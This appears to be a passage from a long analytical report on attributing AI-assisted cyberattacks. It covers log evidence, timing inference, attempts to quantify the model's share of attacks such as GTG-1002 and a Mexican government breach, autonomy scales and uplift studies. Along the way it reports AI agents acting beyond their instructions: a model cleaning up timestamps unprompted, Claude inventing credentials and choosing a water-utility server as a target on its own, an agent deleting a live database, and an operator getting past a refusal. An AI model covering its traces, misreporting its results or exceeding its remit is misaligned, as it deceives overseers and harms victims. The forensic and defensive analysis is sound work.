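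The operator can edit or delete many of these files with an ordinary text editor. In other cases, investigators often test suspicious records by rerunning the program and comparing the traces. Gruber and Hilgert warn that this works less well for agents, because the model may choose different tools for the same input. Different traces on a rerun therefore don't prove forgery, and a deleted transcript may be impossible to recreate. Comparing the files with a copy of the same session on the developer's servers is a much better check.

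The developer may have no log if the operator runs the model locally. Check Point Research reports that users of criminal forums recommend this to avoid monitoring. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) examined Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, three popular programs for running models locally, on Windows and Linux. The experiments recovered readable prompt histories and detailed logs of model use, so the prompts may survive even without a developer log. But llama.cpp has no standard installation folder, which makes its traces harder to find. Murtuza also assumed that the suspect had not encrypted the disk, shredded files or started the computer from a removable drive. An operator who did any of these could leave an investigator with only the victim's records.

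### The victim's system records

A victim's logs show what arrived and when. For a company that uses AWS, the main log is CloudTrail, which records requests to the company's account. Its entries can show which identity made a request, which network address and software it came from, and whether it failed. In an intrusion described on AWS's security blog, the same role and address link a failed attempt to create a user at 15:53 to the unauthorised use of an AI model at 17:25.

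Such links show that events belong to the same intrusion, but not who planned it or whether a person approved each step. The fields can also be misleading. *AWS Suspicious User Agent Fingerprint*, a detection rule from the security company Elastic, checks the software field for Kali Linux, an operating system that security testers and attackers both use. The attacker's software fills in that field, so the attacker can change it.

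CloudTrail's standard event history goes back 90 days, so a company that has not arranged longer storage may lose its records of how a slow intrusion began. An intruder who gains full control of an ordinary server can also alter its records. In the Mexican breach, the model cleaned up timestamps without being prompted.

The tools themselves reveal little about who is using them, but Dekel and Fakterman found that the autonomous agents they tracked left distinct operational traces. An investigator therefore has to look at how the attacker used the tools, including the order of commands, the response to errors and the wording of any text.

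Pasquini and colleagues tested how much a defender can learn from such behaviour by building decoy services to attract attacking agents. One decoy offers fake credentials but first requires a written explanation, because models differ in how they word and organise these. Others probe the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its commands. A decoy might delay its response to measure how long the harness waits, or supply a password to check whether the harness hides it from the model.

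The method picked the right model from 15 candidates about 90 percent of the time. In a separate experiment, it picked the right harness from four candidates 92 percent of the time. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the names became unreliable, but the writing still helped to identify the models. These are good results for a defender who sees only one side of the attack. However, the method needs decoys in place before the attack, and the researchers tested it only on AI agents. It identifies the model behind an attacker already known to be an agent, but a high score would not rule out a person pasting a model's text into the decoy.

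### Timing in the 3AM ransomware attack

In Bitdefender's investigation of the 3AM ransomware attack on British schools, Baciu had no decoys and no access to the attacker's machine. Baciu had to use the commands that arrived and the gaps between them to infer how the human and the model divided the work.

On 13 September 2026, the attacker ran a command and repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later. The attacker ran a version with one small change 49 seconds after that, then a complete rewrite for a different Windows tool after another 47 seconds. A person can repeat a command almost instantly but needs much longer to rewrite one. Here, the rewrite came about as quickly as the repeat and the small change.

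The same pattern held across nine retries. The delay before each one was 40 to 101 seconds, whatever the size of the change, while moving to a new task took minutes. Before the 13 September retries, the commands were simpler and came two to sixteen minutes apart, a plausible pace for someone reading output and deciding what to do next. Baciu interprets this as a person choosing the steps and a model handling the retries.

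Other signs also suggested that a model had written the commands and scripts. One command tried to reach the schools' backup software through a port and login method that did not match the manufacturer's documentation, a typical mistake when a model writes from memory. The attacker's scripts created files to confirm that steps had worked, labelled their own output and came in numbered revisions. The attacker also set up connections between the schools' separate networks, a repetitive job in which problems are usually fixed by reading an error and trying again. Baciu thinks this work suits a model but calls that an interpretation, not a finding.

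The wrong port and the tidy labels are better evidence of who wrote the scripts than of who ran the attack. A person could have asked a model for those scripts weeks earlier and then run them by hand. The timing of the retries is more useful because it comes from the attack itself, but it has other possible explanations. Remote-control software often checks for new commands at fixed intervals, which would set a minimum delay for every retry. An experienced attacker might also keep several versions of a command ready to paste. Nine retries are too few to rule these out, although a model running the attack would explain the timing and the mistakes together better than either alternative.

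Baciu could not tell whether the model ran on the attacker's own computer or on a remote service, and could not rule out pasting by hand. Forty seconds is enough to paste an error message into a chat window and paste the answer back. If that happened, a person decided to continue before each of the nine retries, whereas an agentic loop might have needed no human decisions. The model would have written the new commands in either case, so the uncertainty affects the count of human decisions much more than the count of model-written steps.

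The attacker's own records could probably show which actions the human took and which the model took. An agent program typically saves each command as an action, along with its result, while an ordinary chat history contains the same material as conversation. Without those records, an investigator should report that a model probably wrote the retries and that the number of human decisions is unknown.

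### Why speed does not identify a model

Some victim records show activity far faster than anything in the 3AM attack. Elastic Security Labs' *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds* describes an intrusion that the company calls AI-run, reconstructed from CloudTrail records covering eight identities, four accounts and 16 days. The 56 calls, which are requests to AWS, came about 2.5 milliseconds apart on average.

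No person could type that fast, so a program must have sent the requests. A language model could not have chosen them one at a time either, because it needs longer than 2.5 milliseconds to read a result and write the next command. The requests must have come from a list or script that existed before the burst began. A model may have written the script or decided when to run it, but a person could have done both, and the requests would have arrived just as fast.

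The attacker's software makes this distinction especially important. The intrusion involved CyberStrikeAI, which Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* describes as an open-source platform that combines more than 100 security tools with an "intelligent orchestration engine". Its presence is better evidence of AI involvement than the speed is. But an ordinary tool within the platform could produce a burst like this, so the investigator would still need to find out what started it.

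Defenders were looking for bursts of rapid requests before attacks by AI agents became a common concern. Elastic's *AWS Discovery API Calls via CLI from a Single Resource* (2024) is a rule that raises an alert when one source makes several different information-gathering requests within ten seconds, which may mean that someone is exploring an account with stolen credentials. Ordinary scripts have automated fast requests for decades, so an investigator who attributes every fast sequence to a model will mistake some of this automation for AI activity.

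The slower 3AM retries are therefore better evidence of a model than the 141-millisecond burst. They left enough time for something to read the result, and the next command changed after the previous one failed. A script can also respond to errors, but only in ways its author anticipated. The strongest sign of a model in a victim's records is a sensible response to an error that a script's author would have had little reason to expect.

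### Evidence that supports the finding

An investigator with good logs can still reach a conclusion that the logs do not support. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with 64 saved sessions of AI agents handling tasks at a simulated bank. In one session, an agent read a bill and sent money to the account number printed on it. The agent gave its source only as "in-3", a label for one of its inputs.

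An investigator needs a table linking labels to records to establish which document that label referred to. Yun and colleagues gave two language models the logs without the table and asked which record the agent had cited. In 28 cases, the only justified answer was that the evidence was insufficient. One of the models, Anthropic's Sonnet, gave a definite answer in 26 of them. Of those answers, 22 matched the full record, but they were guesses because the evidence Sonnet received did not establish them. Adding the table improved the supported findings of both models.

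The source of an account number can show who directed a transfer. If the number came from the operator's request, the operator chose the recipient, but if it came from a document that an outsider had altered, the operator may be a victim. Even with the table, the label shows only which source the agent cited, and Yun and colleagues do not treat it as proof of what influenced the model internally. The same caution applies to the written reasoning in OpenClaw's transcripts.

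Investigators increasingly use models to read these records, which adds another source of error. Talos reduced about 15 gigabytes of files to a one-megabyte summary before giving it to language models. Scripts first calculated hashes, which are digital fingerprints that reveal later changes to a file. They also put timestamps into a common format and separated confirmed events from what scanning tools had only flagged. The models were good at summarising scripts and matching them to their output, and researchers checked the results against the original files. Chen reports that much more human review was needed for judgements about intent and AI authorship, which matter most when dividing a crime between a person and a model.

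US federal courts would assess the reliability of such methods under the *Daubert* standard for expert evidence. Relevant questions include whether anyone has tested the method, how often it gives wrong answers and whether other experts accept it. Murtuza argues that recovering prompt histories can meet this standard because other examiners can repeat the steps. Murtuza also cites proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, on machine-generated evidence, as a reason to document the process behind an AI output. The timing analysis in the 3AM case would have more difficulty meeting the *Daubert* standard, because an inference from nine retries has no established error rate. Pasquini and colleagues do report error rates, but for attacks on their own decoys.

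Research on agent forensics is starting to give examiners common methods. Gruber and Hilgert have released a tool that extracts and links OpenClaw's records, and a machine-readable list of where to find them. They also propose a general classification of agent evidence and compared it with published lists of evidence from two related AI systems. The locations and formats of records can change with each software version, so an examiner should document the version before relying on any list.

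An investigator should preserve:

- **The developer's complete account record.** This includes prompts, replies, refusals, tool results, sign-in details and any related accounts, with gaps clearly marked.
- **The operator's machine as found.** Temporary logs and the contents of memory may disappear when it is switched off, so an examiner should copy them before the disk if the warrant allows.
- **The agent's settings and instructions.** These include configuration files and their older versions, standing instructions, saved memory, schedules, approvals and any locally stored models.
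- **The victim's original logs.** A summary is not enough, and the investigator should note any difference between the victim's clock and the developer's.
- **The links between records.** An examiner needs the tables that connect labels, sessions, accounts and commands.
- **Hashes and a chain of custody.** The chain of custody records who handled each item, when, and what they did to it.

Prompt histories often contain medical, financial or other private information unrelated to the crime. Murtuza advises examiners to keep their analysis within the scope of the warrant.

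## Measuring the model's share of planning and execution

After separating the operator's actions from the model's, an investigator must make three choices before reporting the model's share. The first is the unit to count, such as commands, hours, stages of the attack or decisions. The second is the denominator, which is the total to compare the model's part with. The third is how much weight to give each item, and choosing not to set weights means counting every item equally.

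In the freight company case, the model ran all of the roughly 300 commands, so its share of the commands is 100 percent. Suppose it worked for seven hours, while the operator spent three hours picking the company, connecting the software, getting past the refusal and writing the ransom demand. The model's share of the time would then be 70 percent. Its share of the decisions depends on what counts as a decision. The operator made about five: the goal, the company, the two approvals and the demand. If every choice of the next command also counts, the model made about 300 decisions and its share is 98 percent. If only decisions the operation had to wait for count, the model made none and its share is zero.

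Commands are easy to count but represent different amounts of work. One may list a folder while another starts a program that runs all night, and a model that fails 40 times before it succeeds gets credit for 41 commands. Hours are also a poor measure, because a model accumulates time while it waits for a slow server. Both measures also miss work outside the logs. A developer's records begin when the operator first connects, so the total may omit the weeks someone spent choosing victims or building software.

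### Anthropic's estimate for GTG-1002

The most widely quoted share comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic believes a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, ran the campaign. The group connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to standard security tools and used it against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies.

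People chose the targets and started each operation. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and prepared a way in, and a person approved the break-in. Once inside, Claude collected login credentials and worked out which systems they opened, while people authorised access to the most sensitive ones. Claude sorted the stolen data by intelligence value, and a person made the final decision about what to take.

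Anthropic's announcement of the case estimated that humans made these choices at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign", as quoted in Breached.Company's *Anthropic Exposes First AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage*. Anthropic's full report describes operators beginning "campaigns" by entering a target, which suggests one campaign per target rather than one for the whole operation. On that reading, 30 targets would have required 120 to 180 decisions if every attack had run to the end, though most attacks probably did not.

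The full report puts Claude's share at 80 to 90 percent of "all tactical work" and the human share at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". These percentages have different denominators, because total effort should include choosing targets and setting strategy, which tactical work leaves out. If people did 10 to 20 percent of everything, including all of the strategy, then Claude must have done more than 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, unless the strategy took almost no effort.

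Anthropic says that it based the estimate on the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. It gives no count of commands, no formula and no list of what it treated as tactical. Two examples in the report allow a rough check:

- Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving.
- Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes.

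Claude's share of the time was 95 to 97 percent if we compare low figures with low and high with high. Its share of the requests was probably higher, because the operation sent thousands of them at its peak. The published range therefore looks more like an analyst's judgement about effort than a simple share of time or requests. The people who made that judgement had the logs, but they published it in a form that nobody else can recompute.

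### What the critics said about the estimate

People built the framework that ran the attack, and the estimate seems to leave out most of that work. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called the framework the hardest part of the system. Once it existed, an operator entered a target and clicked a button. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so it would have seen little of the construction unless the group had used Claude for that too. Anthropic also found signs that the group later handed its access to other teams, whose work Anthropic would not see either.

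How much this changes the AI's share depends on the crime. For the whole campaign, the construction counts in full toward the total work, which could lower the AI's share considerably. For the intrusion against one of 30 victims, it is reasonable to count only a fraction of the construction, much as a burglar's tools serve many burglaries.

Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions, so most of the work behind the 80 to 90 percent figure may have gone into attacks that failed. The figure averages over successes and failures, but an investigator apportioning one victim's loss would need the model's share of the work in that victim's intrusion.

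Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting credentials that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery. A count of the model's actions would include this wasted effort and might leave out the time people spent catching the errors. CyberScoop identified at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram of the attack at which a person checked Claude's output or sent Claude back to do more work. Klein did not dispute this and described the operation as "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

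Klein responded to the complaint about missing technical indicators by saying that Anthropic had shared them privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Publishing them would not have tested the percentage, because a network address does not show whether the operator or the model chose a command. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, asked for evidence that could test it: prompts, code samples, failures and how often people had to step in. Klein's reply about indicators does not meet that request.

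Other critics doubted the whole account. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card calling it "a marketing stunt". Anthropic has a commercial interest in describing its model as capable, which is a reason to want the logs. But a company that only wanted to advertise would be unlikely to disclose that its model made up credentials.

### Counting commands in the Mexican breach

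The breach of nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026 left much better records. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* quotes the central sentence of the report by Gambit Security, the company that investigated the breach. The operator entered 1,088 prompts, which led to 5,317 commands executed by AI, over 34 sessions. That gives:

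5,317 ÷ 1,088 ≈ 4.9 commands per prompt

1,088 ÷ 34 = 32 prompts per session

On average, the operator typed a prompt after about every five commands, 32 times per session. GTG-1002's operators approved hours of work at a time, but nobody has published a comparable count of their prompts and commands. The freight company's attacker sent perhaps five messages for 300 commands, or about one message for every 60 commands.

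Hackread separately reports that Claude Code ran about 75 percent of the remote commands sent to government computers. This share can't be reliably combined with the 5,317 to work out how many commands the operator typed by hand, because neither Hackread nor SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), which draws on Gambit's full report, says that the two figures have the same base. The 5,317 might include commands that the 75 percent leaves out, or the reverse, so the result could be badly wrong.

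Both operations have a high execution share, at 75 percent of remote commands in one and 80 to 90 percent of tactical work in the other, and Check Point Research describes their architecture as similar. But one operator kept directing the model while the other group mostly supervised, a difference the execution shares hardly reflect. Commands per prompt is more informative here. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to measure agents, includes a related metric, the human intervention rate, which is how often a supervisor must step in to approve, undo or correct an action.

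The number of prompts is only a rough measure of how often the operator intervened. Some of the 1,088 prompts may have changed the plan, while others may have amounted to little more than "continue". SOCRadar mentions that the operator also asked Claude to explain unfamiliar systems. An average can also obscure long unattended runs, such as when Claude edited a script eight times in seven minutes. An investigator with the full record should sort the prompts into new instructions, approvals, corrections and questions, and report the longest run of commands without a prompt alongside the average.

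Some of the operator's direction came before the first session. According to SOCRadar, the operator had set up the project by November 2025, with prepared prompts and approved command patterns. If those patterns let Claude run matching commands without asking, one approval in November could have covered hundreds of commands in January, and a count of prompts would not include that approval.

A count of commands also misses much of what the models did. GPT-4.1 analyzed 305 servers at the federal tax authority and produced 2,597 reports, none of which count as commands on the victims' machines. Dragos, an industrial security company that helped Gambit with one of the victims, describes in *AI in the Breach* a script of about 17,000 lines that Claude wrote by itself, and running that script may count as a single command.

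Dragos examined the breach of a water utility in Monterrey. The operator had asked Claude for a general survey of the utility's office network and had shown no interest in industrial equipment. Claude found a server that linked the office network to the equipment controlling the water system, identified it as an important target and looked for a way in. The attempt to log in failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the control systems. By choosing this target, the model directed part of a breach that a person was otherwise steering closely. A single percentage for execution would not show this.

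### Scoring each stage

A table that scores direction and execution separately at every stage preserves such details. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) offers a precedent, grading security tools on six levels of autonomy and breaking each level down by planning, scanning, exploiting and mitigating. At its Level 2, the AI helps with planning while people execute. GTG-1002 divided the work almost the other way round, with people making the main strategic choices and the AI executing, and that division is hard to place on any single scale of autonomy.

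For the freight company, a stage scores 0 if the operator carried it out, 1 if the model did, and ½ if they shared it. Direction scores ½ when the model proposes a step and the operator approves it.

| Stage | Model's direction | Model's execution |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the company and the goal | 0 | 0 |
| Connecting the model and getting past its refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Finding a weakness | 1 | 1 |
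| Breaking in | ½ (operator approved) | 1 |
| Listing the files | 1 | 1 |
| Copying the customer records | ½ (operator approved) | 1 |
| Demanding payment | 0 | 0 |

The model's direction scores add up to 3 out of 7, or 43 percent, and its execution scores to 4 out of 7, or 57 percent. These totals depend on how the investigator divides and weights the stages, even when the facts of the theft stay the same. If the investigator treats listing and copying the files as one stage, with shared direction, the model's direction falls to 2 out of 6, or 33 percent, and its execution to 50 percent. If the investigator instead doubles the weight of choosing the company, reasoning that the crime began there, the model's direction falls from 43 percent to 38 percent.

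*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) scores eleven incidents for human control on five dimensions, with weights of 0.25, 0.25, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10, and prints every component score so that readers can check the totals. Its hypothetical well-controlled system gets 0.91. Equal weights would give the same result to two decimal places, because that system's five scores all lie between 0.85 and 0.95. Weights matter when scores are far apart, as they are in the freight company table. The paper describes its scores as illustrative and not fitted to labelled data, so there is no test of whether a weight such as 0.30 is right.

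An investigator would do better not to add the table's rows into a total. A prosecutor can see from the first and last rows that the operator chose the victim and took the money. A developer can see that the model found the weakness without specific instructions, and that two approvals offered a chance to intervene. For GTG-1002, the preparation row would include the framework that people built, so the table itself would show the main criticism of Anthropic's figure. For the Mexican breach, the water utility would need its own row, with a high direction score for the model for picking out the server.

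The half scores also do not distinguish an operator who reads a proposal closely from one who types "yes" without looking, so the investigator should note beside each approval how long the operator took and whether they changed anything.

### Autonomy scales

Researchers who compare hundreds of incidents cannot build a table like this for each, and news reports rarely contain enough detail to fill one in. They use a short list of codes instead. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, catalogue 487 public disclosures about AI agents and assign each a level of autonomy:

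- **Assistant.** The system acts within an interaction that a user started and has no continuing task of its own. In one example, Microsoft's Copilot retrieved a malicious email while answering a user.
- **Approval-gated copilot.** A consequential action has to pass an explicit confirmation step.
- **Semi-autonomous.** The agent takes several consequential actions without separate approval, but within a task that a user gave it. The example is a coding agent on the platform Replit that deleted a live database.
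- **Fully autonomous.** The system runs continuously and acts with no person checking at the time, like a bot that chose and published its own posts.

The coder picks the highest level of independent action in the event itself, regardless of how the product is marketed. A separate field records the causal role: whether the agent acted, a person acted on its output, the AI was the target, or someone merely elicited a response. This is useful because someone who asks a chatbot for advice and then personally commits a crime is coded as "human acted on output" at any autonomy level.

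*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) classifies AI incidents using four levels of system autonomy from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). At the lowest, human support, a person acts and uses the system as a tool. With a human in the loop, a person approves or carries out each act before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody reviews the act or can stop it. The coders first identify the act that caused the harm, then ask who could review or stop it before it harmed people.

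The two schemes classify the freight company theft differently. The registry's code is based on the model's highest level of independent action, which was probably semi-autonomous because the model ran long sequences of commands without separate approval. The OECD-based code is based on the harmful act, which was copying the records. The operator approved that, so the theft is a human-in-the-loop case. Both codes are correct, but a lawyer could make the operator seem distant or closely involved by quoting only one.

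The registry's four levels are also too few to separate the cases that matter here. GTG-1002 and the Mexican operator would probably both count as semi-autonomous, even though GTG-1002 approved hours of work at a time and the Mexican operator typed 32 prompts a session.

The codes also don't show that autonomy makes agents more harmful. Among the registry's 336 cases in which a generative system acted, real harm occurred in 8 percent of assistant cases and 54 percent of fully autonomous ones. Kumar and colleagues warn against attributing this difference to autonomy, because many of the assistant cases are flaws that researchers reported before anyone exploited them, while more of the fully autonomous cases are actual attacks and accidents. When they adjusted the full catalogue for how each case came to light, the rates of real harm were 42 percent for assistants and 45 percent for fully autonomous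 systems, though some of the groups were very small.

### Anthropic's risk score for 832 accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 observed actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score between 0 and 100. The score has three components:

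score = actor's threat profile + model's contribution to the requested harm + observed or potential impact

Traditional risk formulas multiply their factors, so if any factor is zero, the risk is zero. Guru and colleagues add theirs so that the score still works when one component is absent or unclear. They give the example of an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces a self-spreading attack program. The user had no criminal intent, but the model's contribution was large and a developer would want to know about it.

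That design suits a developer deciding which accounts to examine first, but the total is a poor measure of the model's share because only one of its three components concerns what the model contributed. A dangerous operator who got modest help can have the same total as a harmless one who got a lot. An investigator would need the contribution component alone, and even that measures how much the model helped towards a harm, not how the operator and the model divided the work.

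Across all the accounts in the study, the number of ATT&CK techniques used correlated only weakly with the risk score (r = 0.27). GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques. The median account used 16, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. GTG-1002 stood out because Claude linked the techniques together and decided what to do next, and ATT&CK has no entry for that. An investigator who measures a model's share by counting the techniques it took part in would miss the most important thing the model did.

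Most of the accounts were unlike GTG-1002. In 69 percent of them, people used Claude to develop tools such as malicious software. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. In the typical account, then, the model helped prepare the attack, and a person may have carried it out. However, the share of medium- or higher-risk accounts rose from 33 percent in the first half of the study to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain some of the rise. They also chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the percentages describe those accounts and not AI-enabled crime in general.

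### Supervision in the September 2026 cases

By September 2026, it was no longer unusual for human operators to supervise agents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of its cyber cases, AI executed or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed what the agents had taken.

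One group of cases, GTG-50014, involved suspected affiliates of the extortion collective ShinyHunters. An affiliate broke into a software provider, extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers, and copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens in about 34 hours. Anthropic writes that "AI agents performed nearly all of the work", and CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* repeated the line. Anthropic does not state the unit or the total behind "nearly all", so the claim is even harder to check than the 2025 range. The account of how the affiliates worked is more informative. They gave the agents general goals and often did not understand the systems they were stealing from.

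Other operators supervised their agents in different ways. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, wrote a file setting the scope for each target and let agents search for weaknesses. A later campaign from the same infrastructure attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking hacktivist, used a team of agents against 42 organisations and got into at least 14.

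GTG-20006, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, shows why a single autonomy code for an operation can mislead. A person made each targeting decision when Claude ran commands inside victims' networks, but agents rebuilt the group's malicious software whenever security products detected it, and scheduled jobs renewed stolen access without human involvement. In the automated workflows, the operators stepped in mainly to edit the instruction files. A count of approvals would not capture the direction they gave through those edits, or through standing instructions like those in the Mexican breach.

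Operations in which the model acted more autonomously were not necessarily more harmful. In GTG-10007, an operation by Chinese-speaking hackers that included two undergraduates, thirteen agents gathered material on a fixed schedule without human involvement. Much of that material was publicly accessible, and the operators were more directly involved in the intrusions. Anthropic notes that several of the most serious compromises in its report came from operations in which a person directed every step. A case can therefore be serious even if the model's share is low.

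These cases have made much of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said in February out of date. Bengio and colleagues knew of the 80 to 90 percent estimate, but wrote that AI systems could not reliably carry out long attacks because they issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. By September, Anthropic was describing agents that attacked several victims at once for hours or days. In GTG-10007, the agents kept records that let them resume a campaign in a later session.

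End-to-end attacks have also happened. Besides the ransomware case Sysdig reported in July, *BlueSTAR* (2026) describes a breach of the AI company Hugging Face that month in which agents took thousands of actions from start to finish. The agents were models under evaluation and no criminal was directing them, so the breach shows what agents can execute but not how criminals divide the work with AI. In Anthropic's criminal and espionage cases, people still chose most of the victims and decided what to do with the proceeds. In a stage table, many of those cases would score close to 1 for execution in the middle rows and close to 0 for direction in the first and last.

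## Testing whether the crime would have happened without the model

To find out what difference the model made, an investigator has to compare the crime with what the same operator, pursuing the same goal, would have done without the model. The result depends on the baseline, which is what the operator would have used instead, such as web search, older tools, another model or a human helper.

Developers can usually make this comparison before anyone else because they hold the prompts. Several have published conclusions about what particular criminals could have done without their models.

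### Claims in developers' reports

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) draws one of the boldest conclusions, about a UK-based ransomware seller whose packages cost $400 to $1,200. It calls the seller's dependence on AI "seemingly complete" and says the seller does not appear able to program the encryption, or the features that hide the software from security products, without Claude. Anthropic bases this on what it could see of the seller's work with Claude and on advertisements on criminal forums.

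The baseline here is the seller working alone. Anthropic does not rule out that the seller could have used another model, adapted somebody else's code or paid a programmer. A person can also rely on a model for everything and still be able to manage without it. The same report describes a Russian-speaking developer who knew Windows very well but relied heavily on Claude to write malware. That developer's prompts might look much like the ransomware seller's, although only the seller seems to have lacked the skill.

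Even if Anthropic is right about the seller, its claim only addresses whether this ransomware would exist without the model. A company attacked by one of the seller's customers would also have to show that the attack would not have happened without this ransomware, because the customer might have bought another product from another criminal.

Anthropic makes a similar claim about North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs under false identities. It writes that they do not appear able to write code or communicate professionally without Claude. The evidence is more persuasive here because some of the workers' questions were very basic. In one of the simulated prompts Anthropic published to illustrate the case, a worker asks how to use Outlook. But North Korea ran this kind of fraud before language models existed, using people it had trained for years. Without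 Claude, a given worker would probably have lost the job, but the regime could have filled some of the jobs with trained workers. How much difference the model made therefore depends on whether the outcome is one worker's salary or the regime's total income.

OpenAI has mostly concluded the opposite. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found no evidence that OpenAI's models gave a Russian-speaking malware developer anything unavailable from "multiple publicly available resources". A Chinese-speaking group that wrote phishing emails was mainly seeking "incremental efficiency in existing workflows". Scripps News quotes Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering team, saying much the same about every case the company had disrupted.

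OpenAI's baseline is what the operators could have done with public material and the skills they already had. It found no evidence that its models made a difference beyond that. It points out that the models refused clearly malicious requests, that most of the remaining requests were for ordinary components, and that the activity matched well-known criminal methods. But OpenAI acknowledges that it could not verify what the Russian-speaking developer did outside its platform. It would not have seen, for example, whether the developer had spent a month stuck on a problem before asking about it, so its finding does not show that the models made no difference.

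OpenAI and Anthropic may disagree less than they seem to, because a capability can be new to the operator without being new to the world. The UK seller's ransomware used known evasion techniques, so it contained little that was novel in OpenAI's sense, but Anthropic could still be right that the seller was unable to build it alone. A but-for finding about one crime depends on whether that operator could have committed it without the model.

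Both companies have an interest in the answer. If a model adds only efficiency, its developer looks less responsible for the crimes, which helps OpenAI with courts and regulators. Anthropic's claims could hurt it in a lawsuit, which makes them somewhat more credible. But they also make Claude look powerful and Anthropic's investigators look necessary, so they are not entirely against its interest.

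More recent reports use other baselines or none. In September 2026, Anthropic defined uplift as how much more harm an operator caused with AI than without it, and said it considers speed, scale and depth. It wrote that a hacktivist, several criminals and a state espionage operator had each run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people "even just a year ago". This baseline, a team of people at an earlier date, is useful for describing a trend but does not show what the hacktivist would have done in 2026, when other models were available.

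OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) offers a better kind of evidence that a model's effect was small. In one influence operation, some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI concludes that how popular the accounts were probably mattered more than the use of AI. The comparison supports that conclusion because the model wrote both the successful and unsuccessful posts, but it does not show how many posts the operators would have written by hand.

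OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) makes no claim about what a group of scammers in Cambodia would have done without ChatGPT. That seems right given the evidence. OpenAI estimates from the scammers' own messages that they may have contacted hundreds of people, and says it could not verify the losses they mentioned.

### The argument from public information

Developers also argue that a model only repeated what anyone could have looked up. *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible* (Schneider, 2026) reports that Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation over a gunman's conversations with ChatGPT before a shooting at Florida State University. Kate Waters, an OpenAI spokeswoman, replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers that "could be found broadly across public sources on the internet". The baseline for this argument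 is what the same person could have done with a search engine. OpenAI was the subject of the investigation, so it had a direct interest in making this argument.

An examiner can check whether the user could have found the same information without the model by searching for each answer in the chat log, using the tools available on the date of the chat, and recording how long each search takes. The examiner should begin with the words the user typed, because an expert would know better search terms. If the examiner finds every answer within a minute or two, the model probably added little information.

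Even if every fact was public, the argument is weaker if a search would have taken longer. The facts may have been spread over ten pages, some of them wrong, and the model may have chosen the correct facts and fitted them to the user's situation. The availability of the information also doesn't show that this person would have looked for it. A search history helps here, since someone who regularly looked up similar things would probably have looked this up too. Waters also said that ChatGPT had not encouraged harmful activity. An investigator can't test that claim with a search engine and has to read the conversation itself.

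### How trials measure uplift

Uplift is how much a model increases a person's chance of success, speed or scale over a stated baseline. To measure it, researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without a model, give everyone the same task and compare the results. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average in skill and motivation, so the results of the group without the model show roughly how the other group would have done without it. If p1 is the success rate with the model and p0 the rate without it, researchers can report the difference, p1 − p0, or the ratio, p1/p0.

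*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial in a physical biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. After everyone had four hours of training in using models, 76 were randomly assigned to a group that could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

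The participants worked alone on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Together, these tasks represent making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave participants objectives but no protocols, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. The main outcome was whether participants completed the middle three tasks.

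Of the 77 people with models, 4 succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

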